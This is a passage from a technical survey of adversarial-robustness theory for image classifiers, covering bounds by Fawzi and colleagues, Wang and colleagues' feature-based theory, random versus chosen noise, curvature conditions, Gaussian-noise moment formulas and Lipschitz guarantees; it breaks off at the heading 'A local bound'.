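Fawzi and colleagues then trained five SVMs to tell fours from fives in MNIST, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images. They shifted each digit at random by up to three pixels in each direction and rescaled it to an l2 norm of 1. One SVM was linear, two used polynomial kernels of degree two and three, and two used an RBF kernel, which compares an image with training images and gives more weight to the closest ones. A narrower RBF kernel lets the boundary bend more freely.

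They estimated robustness on the training images with a penalised search like that of Szegedy and colleagues, so the true values may be lower. They compared these estimates with the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class. They repeated the test on photographs of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
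|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Degree two | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Degree three | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| Distance between classes | | 0.72 | | 0.39 |

On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were both more accurate and more robust. The perturbations needed to change the narrow RBF classifier's output were four times as large as those for the linear classifier, and nearly half as long as the distance between the classes. On the photographs, this advantage almost disappeared. The degree-two classifier was slightly less robust than the linear one, and a perturbation about a sixth as long as the distance between the classes changed the output of even the best classifier.

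Fawzi and colleagues found the linear classifier's fragility on digits unsurprising because half the distance between the class means is only 0.14, but that figure leaves out the risk term. The classifier mislabelled 4.8% of its training images, which raises the limit on its robustness to about 0.24 without an intercept and 0.33 with one. On the photographs, half the distance between the means is 0.06, but a training error of 14.5% raises the limit to at least 0.35, nearly the whole distance between the classes. The measured robustness was 0.04, far below this limit, so the theorem is consistent with the result but does not explain it.

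The theorem also does not meet a standard that Fawzi and colleagues set. They assumed that a perturbation cannot change what an image shows if it is no longer than a tenth of the distance between the classes, and said that a bound below this level certifies that a classifier is not robust. Even at zero risk, the linear limit is 0.14 for the digits, where the level is 0.072, and 0.06 for the photographs, where it is 0.039. The searches found small perturbations on both tasks, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that they exist.

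The quadratic limits are weaker still, at 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, with zero risk and the smallest possible K. The degree-two machine made no errors on its training digits, so moving any of them to the nearest digit of the other class must change its label. Even without the theorem, this means that the machine's robustness cannot exceed 0.72. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 lowers the theorem's limit on the digits to 0.7, which is only slightly tighter than 0.72. Fawzi and colleagues took the gap between the limits and the measurements as a sign that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust, but it could equally well mean that the bound is loose.

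### Convolutional networks of different sizes

The theorems don't cover CNNs, so Fawzi and colleagues studied these networks experimentally. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 50 5×5 filters in each layer. They stopped training early where necessary to give all three networks an error rate of about 35%, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't distort the comparison. They then used DeepFool to measure each image's distance to the boundary and divided it by the image's norm.

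Robustness rose considerably from one layer to two and only slightly from two to three, but it remained small in all three networks. Varying the number of filters in a one-layer network between about 10 and 100 had hardly any effect. On ImageNet, perturbations of about 0.3% of the image's norm changed the classifications of both VGG-16 and VGG-19, so VGG-19's three extra layers made no visible difference.

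The results for depth fit the idea that flexibility helps, at least in very small networks, but the results for the number of filters do not, since adding filters also lets a network represent more functions. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that flexibility is hard to measure in a neural network, whereas for a polynomial it can be measured by the degree. Because of early stopping, the three networks may also have differed in training time as well as depth.

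### Is low flexibility the cause?

Fawzi and colleagues concluded from the theorems and experiments that classifiers are unstable because their flexibility is low compared with the difficulty of the task. They offered this as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that deep networks are too linear. The two explanations overlap, since linear classifiers are among the least flexible useful classifiers.

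One part of the claim is certainly true. If one family of classifiers contains another, its most robust member at a given risk is at least as robust as the other family's. But the larger family also contains fragile members, and training may well select one of them. The stripe task has such a classifier:

$$g(x) = (x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)^2 - 2\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2).$$

This quadratic classifier gives 0.42 for both vertical lines and −0.38 for both horizontal ones, so it makes no errors. Shuffling the four pixels leaves its value unchanged, so it cannot depend on the direction of the line. Its robustness is 0.07, which is a tenth of the robustness of (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) and lower than that of the linear classifier. Both quadratic classifiers satisfy the conditions of the theorem with K = 1 and have the same upper limit of 2.2. A training method that rewards only correct labels does not favor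 the more robust one.

Fawzi and colleagues worded the claim more carefully over time. In a March 2016 version of the paper, they wrote that their results suggest it is harder to find adversarial examples for more flexible classifiers. In the 2017 journal version, they suggest only that flexible families contain robust classifiers, and they add that the theorems do not imply that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one. The abstract still attributes the instability to low flexibility.

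Deep networks pose a problem for this explanation because they are far more flexible than any quadratic classifier, yet tiny perturbations change their answers. The explanation could still hold if what matters is flexibility relative to the task, since sorting photographs into 1,000 classes may require more flexibility than even a deep network has. Testing this would mean calculating the limit for deep networks and seeing whether it is low.

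The paper contains a general lemma that might make this possible. Suppose that for some constants τ and γ, with γ no greater than 1, the distance from any x to the boundary is at most τ|f(x)|^γ. Then, for equally common classes,

$$\rho(f) \;\le\; 4^{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{1}f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{-1}f(x) + 2R(f)\max_x|f(x)|\Big)^{\gamma},$$

where the subscripts indicate the class over which to average. Linear classifiers have γ = 1 and τ = 1/‖w‖, and quadratic ones have γ = ½. Mathematicians had already shown that suitable constants exist for very broad classes of functions, including piecewise linear ones such as many CNNs, for which γ is 1. But nobody had a usable value of τ for a CNN, and without one the lemma gives no number. The average scores in the formula also belong to the particular network, so a further step would be needed to reach a limit that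 depends only on the data and the risk.

Adversarial training later provided more direct evidence, because it makes CNNs much more robust by changing their weights, not the set of functions they can represent. Ordinary training searches the same set, so a lack of flexibility cannot be the main reason that it fails to find robust networks. Flexibility may still matter once training rewards robustness, since larger networks reached a lower loss in Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarial training experiments.

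By November 2017, two of the three researchers who proved the theorems, including Fawzi, had qualified the explanation in a review written with Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli. They repeated that polynomial classifiers of higher degree tend to be more robust, but for neural networks they called the relation between flexibility and robustness "not well understood" and an open problem. They suggested instead that deep networks may rely on proxy concepts, like the brightness shift in the stripe task, that separate the classes in the data but are not what people use.

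### Robustness relative to a human judge

Wang and colleagues had put this idea at the centre of their 2016 theory. Using their split between feature extraction and decision, they define an adversarial example as a pair of images that a human judge finds almost identical and labels the same, but that the network labels differently. In symbols, with subscript 1 for the network and 2 for the judge,

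$$f_1(x)\neq f_1(x'), \qquad f_2(x)=f_2(x'), \qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2,$$

where g extracts the features, d measures distance between them and δ₂ is a small constant. Wang and colleagues call a network strong-robust if such pairs almost never occur.

Their main theorem says that a network is strong-robust if and only if images that are close in the judge's feature space are also close in the network's. They conclude that a single unnecessary feature is enough to ruin robustness. Suppose the judge uses one feature and the network uses that one and another. Changing the second feature can then move an image across the network's boundary without affecting the feature the judge uses. Their practical example is a pair of classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Both classifiers relied on superficial features, such as the presence of a long comment section, and an automated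 search had evaded both every time.

Classifiers fall into four cases under this theory. A network that uses exactly the judge's features is robust and can be accurate. One that leaves some of them out is robust but cannot be accurate. One that uses all of them and adds others can be accurate but is not robust. A network that leaves out necessary features and adds unnecessary ones can be neither robust nor accurate.

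The stripe task contradicts the last case. The linear classifier uses only brightness, yet it labels every image correctly because brightness and direction always go together in the data. The theory does not account for classifiers that use an unnecessary feature in place of a necessary one.

The proof of the theorem has a gap too. To show that a strong-robust network must satisfy the condition, Wang and colleagues consider two images that are close for the judge but far apart in the network's features, and infer that the network labels them differently. This does not follow, because both images may lie on the same side of the boundary. A network could extract the value of a background pixel and then give it no weight in the decision, in which case the extra feature would not make the network less robust. The converse also requires that images less than some fixed distance apart in the network's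 features almost always get the same label, but this fails for images close to the boundary.

The remaining claim is that an unnecessary feature makes a network fragile if a change too small for a person to notice can move the feature far enough to alter the decision. This is useful because it accounts for g(x) and (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), which flexibility does not distinguish. But the claim is harder to apply than the linear bound. Computing the distance between two class means takes a few lines of code, whereas Wang and colleagues had to replace the judge's distance with the l-infinity norm in their own experiments.

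Wang and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method that feeds a network each image with a randomly perturbed copy and penalises differences between their features. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained this way kept 66.0% accuracy when the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, compared with 20.9% for the original network. On MNIST, the method raised accuracy only from 91.5% to 92.8%, less than adversarial training did. They tested it only with a single-step attack, which masked gradients can easily defeat, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 may not be real.

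The original VGG network was much less sensitive to random changes of the same size, which left its accuracy at 93.8%. Wang and colleagues inferred that its feature space stretches some directions in pixel space far more than others, and that an attack finds the most stretched ones. They did not calculate how large the difference between random and chosen perturbations should be, but Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had already done so for linear classifiers.

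## Why random noise does less harm than chosen noise

A chosen perturbation points directly toward the decision boundary, whereas almost all of the length of random noise lies in directions parallel to the boundary. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues observed that MNIST networks tolerated random noise several times larger than the chosen perturbations that fooled them. For a flat boundary, the expected size of this difference can be calculated and depends on the input dimension d.

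### The square root of d

Suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance Δ from an image, and let u be the unit vector pointing from the image straight at the boundary. A perturbation of length t along a unit vector v brings the image closer to the boundary by t(v·u). If v = u, the image reaches the boundary at t = Δ.

Now pick v at random, with every direction equally likely. The squares of its d components add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. This remains true if one turns the axes so that one of them lies along u. The component of v toward the boundary is therefore about 1/√d in size, and the perturbation has to be longer by the inverse of that:

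$$t = \frac{\Delta}{|v\cdot u|} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\Delta.$$

For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, which sets the scale of the effect, but the distance to the boundary varies widely between directions. In high dimension, √d(v·u) follows a standard normal distribution almost exactly, so if we search both ways along a random line, the median distance to the boundary is about 575Δ, and one line in twenty reaches it within about 200Δ.

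### The 2015 theorem

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this law for linear classifiers with two classes in their 2015 analysis. They dealt with the variation between directions by tolerating a small probability p of a label change. Draw a sphere of radius η around an image and pick a point on it at random. The robustness to random noise at that image is the largest η for which the label changes with a probability of at most p. Let ρ_p(f) be the average of this radius over the data, and let ρ(f) be the average distance to the boundary, as before. For any p above 0 and below 1/12,

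$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}}\;\rho(f)\;\le\;\rho_p(f)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-12p}}\;\rho(f).$$

At p = 0.01 the limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. Images in the task with vertical and horizontal lines are 50 by 50 pixels, so d = 2,500 and random noise must be between 15 and 53 times as long as the shortest damaging perturbation. With no tolerance (p = 0), the advantage of random noise disappears, because any sphere that extends past the boundary has a small cap on the far side where a random point could land.

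Fawzi and colleagues also measured both kinds of robustness for their SVMs that tell fours from fives, using 500 random points per sphere and p = 0.01. The linear SVM withstood noise of length 0.97, about 12 times the average distance from a digit to its boundary, which was 0.08. The digits had length 1, so this noise was about as long as a digit. For the polynomial SVMs of degree two and three, the noise lengths were 2.15 and 2.51, or 11 and 10 times their average distances. The theorem does not cover these two SVMs, but their ratios still fall between 8.6 and 30, its limits for d = 784.

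The RBF machines were left out because their robustness to random noise can be infinite. These classifiers often give one class a few small pockets of the input space and the other class everything else. Random noise added to an image of the other class may then land in a pocket less than 1% of the time, however large the noise is. The square-root law can therefore fail badly when the boundary is not flat.

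### Noise that is only partly random

Real disturbances can be partly random and partly chosen. For example, an attacker might be able to add only certain patterns to an image but be free to choose their strengths. In 2016 Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced semi-random noise for these cases. It is the worst perturbation inside a randomly chosen subspace of dimension m. When m is 1, the subspace is a random line, and when m equals the input dimension d, the attacker can choose any perturbation.

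The flat case needs only a small change to the argument above. Inside the subspace, the best direction is the projection of u onto it, which is the part of u that the subspace contains. Projecting a fixed direction onto a random subspace is equivalent to keeping m components of a random direction and dropping the rest. The squares of those m components add up to about m/d, so the projection has a length of about √(m/d), and the shortest label-changing perturbation in the subspace has a length of about

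$$\|r_S\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\Delta.$$

The table shows this calculation for d = 150,528. The last column applies the law to GoogLeNet, for which DeepFool found an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's norm.

| Dimension of the subspace, m | Factor √(d/m) | Implied perturbation for GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (free choice) | 1 | 0.19% of the image's norm |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10 | 1.9% |
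| 10 | 123 | 23% |
| 1 (random direction) | 388 | 74% |

An attacker restricted to 1% of the available dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a classifier very fragile to chosen perturbations is also fragile to noise that is almost entirely random.

Their theorem for linear classifiers with any number of classes limits how much the factor can vary by chance. The limits are wide for a single direction but tighten quickly as m grows. For 1,000 classes and m = 1,505, they are 9.2 and 10.9 times the distance to the boundary, and they hold with a probability of about 90%.

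Fawzi and colleagues also hid a message in a photograph. They built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different positions and sizes, with d about 228 times m, and searched it for a combination that would change the network's label. The network labelled the result "pineapple", although it looked the same as the original photograph. The law would predict a perturbation about 15 times the minimum, though it does not strictly apply because the subspace was not random.

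### How much the boundary may bend

The law needs a condition on the boundary's curvature. If the boundary is a sphere of radius Δ centred on the image, for example, it is equally far away in every direction, so random noise does as much harm as chosen noise.

Mathematicians have several definitions of curvature for surfaces in high dimension. Fawzi and colleagues devised one for decision boundaries, based on the largest ball that fits against them. Take a point on the boundary between two classes, and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies wholly on one side. Do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. Let q be the smallest such radius at any point of the boundary. The curvature is

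$$\kappa = \frac{1}{q}.$$

Balls of any size fit against a single flat boundary, so its curvature is zero. A boundary made of widely separated spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R. Under this definition, narrow gaps also raise the curvature, even between flat boundaries. If a class occupies a slab of width w between two flat, parallel boundaries, no ball inside it can have a radius above w/2, so the curvature is 2/w.

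For two classes whose boundary lies at a distance Δ from the image, the law holds approximately if

$$\kappa \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d\,\Delta}.$$

Here ζ depends on m and the required level of certainty, and is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds or more. Under this condition, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m)Δ, apart from the allowance for chance that linear classifiers also need.

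The condition can be derived roughly as follows. At a distance t along its tangent plane, a surface of curvature κ is about κt²/2 away from the plane. Semi-random noise travels t = √(d/m)Δ, almost all of it along the plane, so the gap between the boundary and the plane is about κΔ²d/(2m). For this gap to be at most a tenth of Δ, κ must be at most 0.2m/(dΔ), which is the condition with ζ = 1.

The condition becomes very strict as m falls. For an ImageNet input and m = 1,505, the balls must have a radius of at least 500Δ. The minimum rises to about 75,000Δ for m = 10 and about 750,000Δ for one random direction. These figures leave out ζ, which for a single direction can be in the hundreds or more. At the distance DeepFool measured for GoogLeNet, 750,000Δ is more than 1,400 times the norm of the image. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the law may still hold for a boundary more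 curved than the condition allows.

With many classes, the condition applies separately to each boundary between the image's class and another class. Three classes can meet at a sharp corner even if all the boundaries between pairs are flat, and the theorem still holds when they do. The condition does not apply to classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter.

### The test on trained networks

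Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, a small CNN, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two ImageNet networks. For each image, they used a method similar to DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation that changed the label, first without restriction and then within a random subspace. They divided the second length by the first, divided that ratio by √(d/m), and averaged the results over 1,000 random samples per network. The average would be 1 if the law were exact.

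| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, a close fit for a formula with no adjustable constants. Individual results varied more, especially for small subspaces. At m = d/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST, where m is only about 8, and 0.08 for VGG-19.

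The averages also tend to rise slightly as m shrinks. On ImageNet, chance differences between subspaces would raise the average by less than 0.1% if the boundary were flat, so the 4% excess has some other cause. The boundary may curve slightly away from the images, or the search may overestimate more when confined to a subspace.

The smallest subspace in the table has m = d/100, so the experiment confirms the law for factors from 1 to 10. It does not include an average for a single random direction, where the factor for ImageNet is 388 and the curvature condition is strictest. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated that case with one photograph of a cauliflower. A random, a semi-random (m = 10) and a worst-case perturbation each made VGG-F label it "artichoke". The random noise was clearly visible, and the semi-random noise was much less so.

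### Was the curvature really small?

Fawzi and colleagues took the close fit as a sign that the boundaries have little curvature. This is reasonable, but the theorem shows only that low curvature implies the law, not the reverse. They said that κ is hard to estimate in high dimension, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary for three classifiers. Each slice contained a random direction and the shortest perturbation for one image. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. In one setting, the drawn lines curved little enough to satisfy the condition at m = d/1,000.

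Slices of this kind can easily miss a few strongly curved directions. Suppose the boundary bends with a radius of only Δ in ten directions and is flat in all the others. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions has only a very small component along those ten, so a typical slice would show a curve with a radius of about 15,000Δ, which looks like a straight line. The largest ball that fits would still have a radius of at most Δ, far below what the theorem requires. Later experiments found directions of high curvature, many of them shared between images.

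The theorem also assumes smooth boundaries. VGG-19's nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, so its boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball can touch a crease from the side where the pieces form an angle of less than 180 degrees, so by the definition above, the curvature there is infinite, however slight the crease. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to VGG-19, although its conclusion holds very well for that network. The result may depend on a weaker condition, perhaps on the average curvature over a larger area.

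### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If the boundary is flat, one can also work backward from the errors that random noise causes to calculate the distance to the boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues did this for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every input value. They assumed that noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

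The component of Gaussian noise in any fixed direction is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. A correctly classified image at distance Δ from a flat boundary gets the wrong label when the component toward the boundary exceeds Δ. The error rate p over many noisy copies of the image is therefore

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

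where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.54 for d = 3,072, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error is. If the image had only three input values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

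The formula also gives the constant that the 2015 theorem does not specify. Random noise crosses a flat boundary 1% of the time when its length is Δ√d/2.33, or 0.43Δ√d. For the MNIST digits, this predicts that the noise must be 12.0 times as long as the distance to the boundary. The published figures for the linear SVM, 0.97 and 0.08, give a ratio of 12.1.

The formula does not contain the dimension d, so for a fixed distance to the boundary, a given σ causes the same error rate in a small image as in a large one. The length of noise with a given strength per pixel grows with √d, which helps explain factors such as 388. Fawzi and colleagues called their result a "blessing of dimensionality" because an image very close to the boundary can still withstand long random noise. But high dimension only makes the nearest error look surprisingly close compared with the length of a camera's noise,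 without making that noise less harmful.

### Does the formula hold for deep networks?

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would predict from σ, including on networks trained with Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther from the images than predicted.

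The prediction could be far off for individual images. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts from this rate that the nearest point with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, so the error rate for one wrong label can be a poor guide to the distance to another.

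Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples can be explained without assuming that the decision boundary has strange properties, because they lie about as far from the clean image as the error rate on noisy images would predict. This leaves open why the networks make so many errors on noisy images.

The formula also shows how hard it is to judge robustness from noise alone. If the distance in the CIFAR-10 example rose from 0.23 to 1, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1% to below 10⁻²³, which no sampling experiment could distinguish from zero. Estimating the distance would then require noise strong enough to cause errors, and the assumption that the boundary is flat over a greater distance.

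### A bound for noisy images

Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a fraction p of an image's noisy copies, and p is below one half, then the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that at least half of the copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. The bound is exact when the boundary is flat and every point on one side of it is an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error.

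Among all classifiers with the same error rate in noise, those with a flat boundary keep the typical noisy copy of an image as far from an error as possible. This partly contradicts the suspicion that linearity makes classifiers fragile. Ford and colleagues tested five networks by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searching for the error nearest to each copy. All five networks were close to the maximum distance for their error rate, so they could keep noisy images much farther from errors only by making fewer errors in noise.

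The inequality applies to noisy copies of an image, while most attacks start from the clean image. This difference matters for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small chosen perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Randomised smoothing, a later method, uses noisy copies to obtain guarantees for the original image, but only by changing how the classifier chooses its label.

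### Noise as a check on defences

If chosen and random perturbations test nearly the same property, a defence that really moves the boundary away should usually help against both. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that others had already defeated, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test doesn't use gradients, so masking them cannot distort it. But the MNIST network would have failed it despite being more robust, so a poor result is a reason to suspect a defence, not proof that it doesn't work.

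Training that makes a classifier more robust to noise can lower its accuracy under other kinds of image damage. Training an Inception v3 network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog and contrast changes alter all the pixels in a coordinated way, so the argument about random directions does not apply to them.

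Errors on noisy images are also hard to eliminate by training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Exact formulas for a small network

Ford and colleagues had to estimate error rates by running networks on many noisy copies. For a very small network, one can calculate part of the answer directly. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, studied networks of the form

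$$g(x) = B\max(Ax + c_1,\,0) + c_2.$$

The network applies an affine step (weighted sums plus constants), then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a second affine step. Convolutions are weighted sums, so this form includes small CNNs.

If x is Gaussian, each number that enters the ReLU is Gaussian too. Call its mean a and its standard deviation s. The ReLU cuts off the negative part of the bell curve, and what remains has the average

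$$\mathbb{E}\max(z,0) = a\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{a}{s}\right),$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a = 1 and s = 2, this gives 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. Without noise the output would be 1, so noise that averages zero still raises the average output by 0.40. Weighting these averages by the entries of B and adding c₂ gives the exact mean of every class score.

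The variance is harder because the numbers entering the ReLU depend on the same pixels and tend to vary together. It requires the average product for every pair. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of one pair and r their correlation. If both means are zero, the average product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,0)\max(z_2,0)\big] = \frac{s_1 s_2}{2\pi}\Big(r\arcsin r + \sqrt{1-r^2}\Big) + \frac{r\,s_1 s_2}{4}.$$

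The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the two averages, and summing the covariances, weighted by B, gives the variance of each score. The 2018 formula requires noise centred on zero and no constants in the first layer. Noise around a photograph is centred on the photograph, so the formula did not give the exact variance in the most useful case.

Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed both restrictions. Their general formula contains an infinite series, but 20 terms kept errors to about 0.003 or less in their tests, and they used five terms in most experiments. The series converges poorly only when the correlation is close to ±0.71.

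The mean and variance of the correct class's lead over another class do not determine how often noise changes the label. Suppose the lead averages 5 points under noise, with a variance of 4. If it were normally distributed, it would vanish in 0.6% of cases. Without that assumption, a standard inequality shows only that it vanishes in at most 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of cases. Even an exact error rate would apply only to random noise, and converting it into a distance to the boundary would again require the boundary to be flat.

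### What deeper networks lose

To use the formulas on a deeper network, Bibi and colleagues kept one ReLU layer and replaced everything before and after it with linear approximations. The formulas give the exact mean and variance for this simplified network, but not for the real one, where noise can switch units on or off in every layer instead of just one.

They first tried the method on six small networks with random weights. The calculated means were accurate for all six, but the variances tended to be less accurate for the deeper networks. They then tested LeNet on MNIST digits, again comparing the formulas with 75,000 noisy samples. The calculated means were close for most classes, but for two of the ten, the sampled means were 0.58 and 0.70 times the calculated ones. The sampled variance was on average about half the calculated variance, partly because they used the zero-centred formula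 for noise centred on a digit.

Alfadly and colleagues repeated the comparison with the general formula. The table gives the average relative error on LeNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise level σ | Mean | Variance, 2018 formula | Variance, 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 19.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.5% | 19.6% | 15.3% |

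The error in the mean grows with the noise, as expected of an approximation that is accurate only near one image. The 10% error in the variance at the lowest noise level does not fit this pattern, so it must have another source, possibly the shortened series.

Keeping an earlier ReLU layer makes the approximation more accurate but takes more memory, because early layers contain many more numbers. Alfadly and colleagues therefore kept a late one. Each image also needs its own approximation. When they shared 250 approximations among the 10,000 test digits, the error in the mean at σ = 0.05 rose from 10.9% to 51.6%.

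Bibi and colleagues tested the formula for the mean on AlexNet by adding very faint Gaussian noise to a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images. The formula predicted that the perturbation would fool AlexNet on 38.62% of 50,000 images, close to the 38.70% measured without the noise. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because they had built each approximation around the perturbed image itself, and noise that faint hardly tested it. Even with such faint noise, the calculated order of the top five classes was right for only 80.5% of the images.

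Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, avoided linearisation by passing means and covariances through the network one layer at a time. They found a series for the covariance of two outputs that works for the ReLU and several other nonlinear steps. With h₁ and h₂ for the average outputs as functions of the input means a₁ and a₂, it is

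$$\mathrm{Cov} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{r^k}{k!}\left(s_1^k\,\frac{\partial^k h_1}{\partial a_1^k}\right)\left(s_2^k\,\frac{\partial^k h_2}{\partial a_2^k}\right).$$

The series is exact if the inputs to the nonlinear step are Gaussian. This holds in the first layer, but the outputs of a ReLU are never negative and so cannot be Gaussian. Wright and colleagues assume that the weighted sums in the next layer are Gaussian again, which is plausible when each sum combines many numbers that are not too closely related. Unlike linearisation, their method keeps the nonlinear steps, but it relies on this assumption about the noise inside the network.

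Bibi and colleagues also used their formulas to design Gaussian noise that makes LeNet mistake a nine for another digit. This is consistent with random noise being fairly harmless, because the designed noise combined a chosen shift with a small random part. Their optimisation could shift the average of each pixel by up to 30 on a scale of 255, while the random part had a standard deviation of at most about 1.4.

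## Guarantees calculated for a particular trained network

A lower bound on the pointwise robustness Δ(x; f) gives a radius around the image x within which no perturbation changes the label. The bound is calculated from the network's weights rather than by searching for damaging perturbations, so it covers every possible attack within that radius. A low error rate in random noise or a failed attack gives no such guarantee, because a damaging perturbation could still exist very close to the image. It is hard to find a bound large enough to be useful, although finding some bound is easy.

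### Multiplying the layers' constants

The simplest bounds use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's list of scores has a Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, a perturbation r moves the list by at most L‖r‖, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L‖r‖. If the top class leads every other class by at least m points, then

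$$\Delta(x;f)\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on L for AlexNet in 2013. A layer that computes weighted sums has a constant equal to the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so this step has a constant of at most 1. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on L.

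For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, the limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 793,000. If the top class leads by 10 points, the guaranteed radius is 0.000009. The perturbations that changed AlexNet's labels had an l2 norm of about 2.5, so the true distance to the nearest label change could be anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small product would rule out damaging perturbations, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

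The product is usually far too high because no single perturbation is stretched by the maximum amount in every layer. Suppose one layer triples its first value and divides its second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9. But together the layers return the input unchanged, which means their actual constant is 1.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the Lipschitz constants during training. In principle this need not reduce accuracy. If images of different classes are always at least c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c labels every image correctly and keeps that label under any perturbation smaller than c/2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) makes this argument and attributes the poor guarantees in practice to the training methods of the time. The guarantees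 were about as weak on training images as on new ones, and neither larger networks nor longer training seemed to improve them much.

### A local bound

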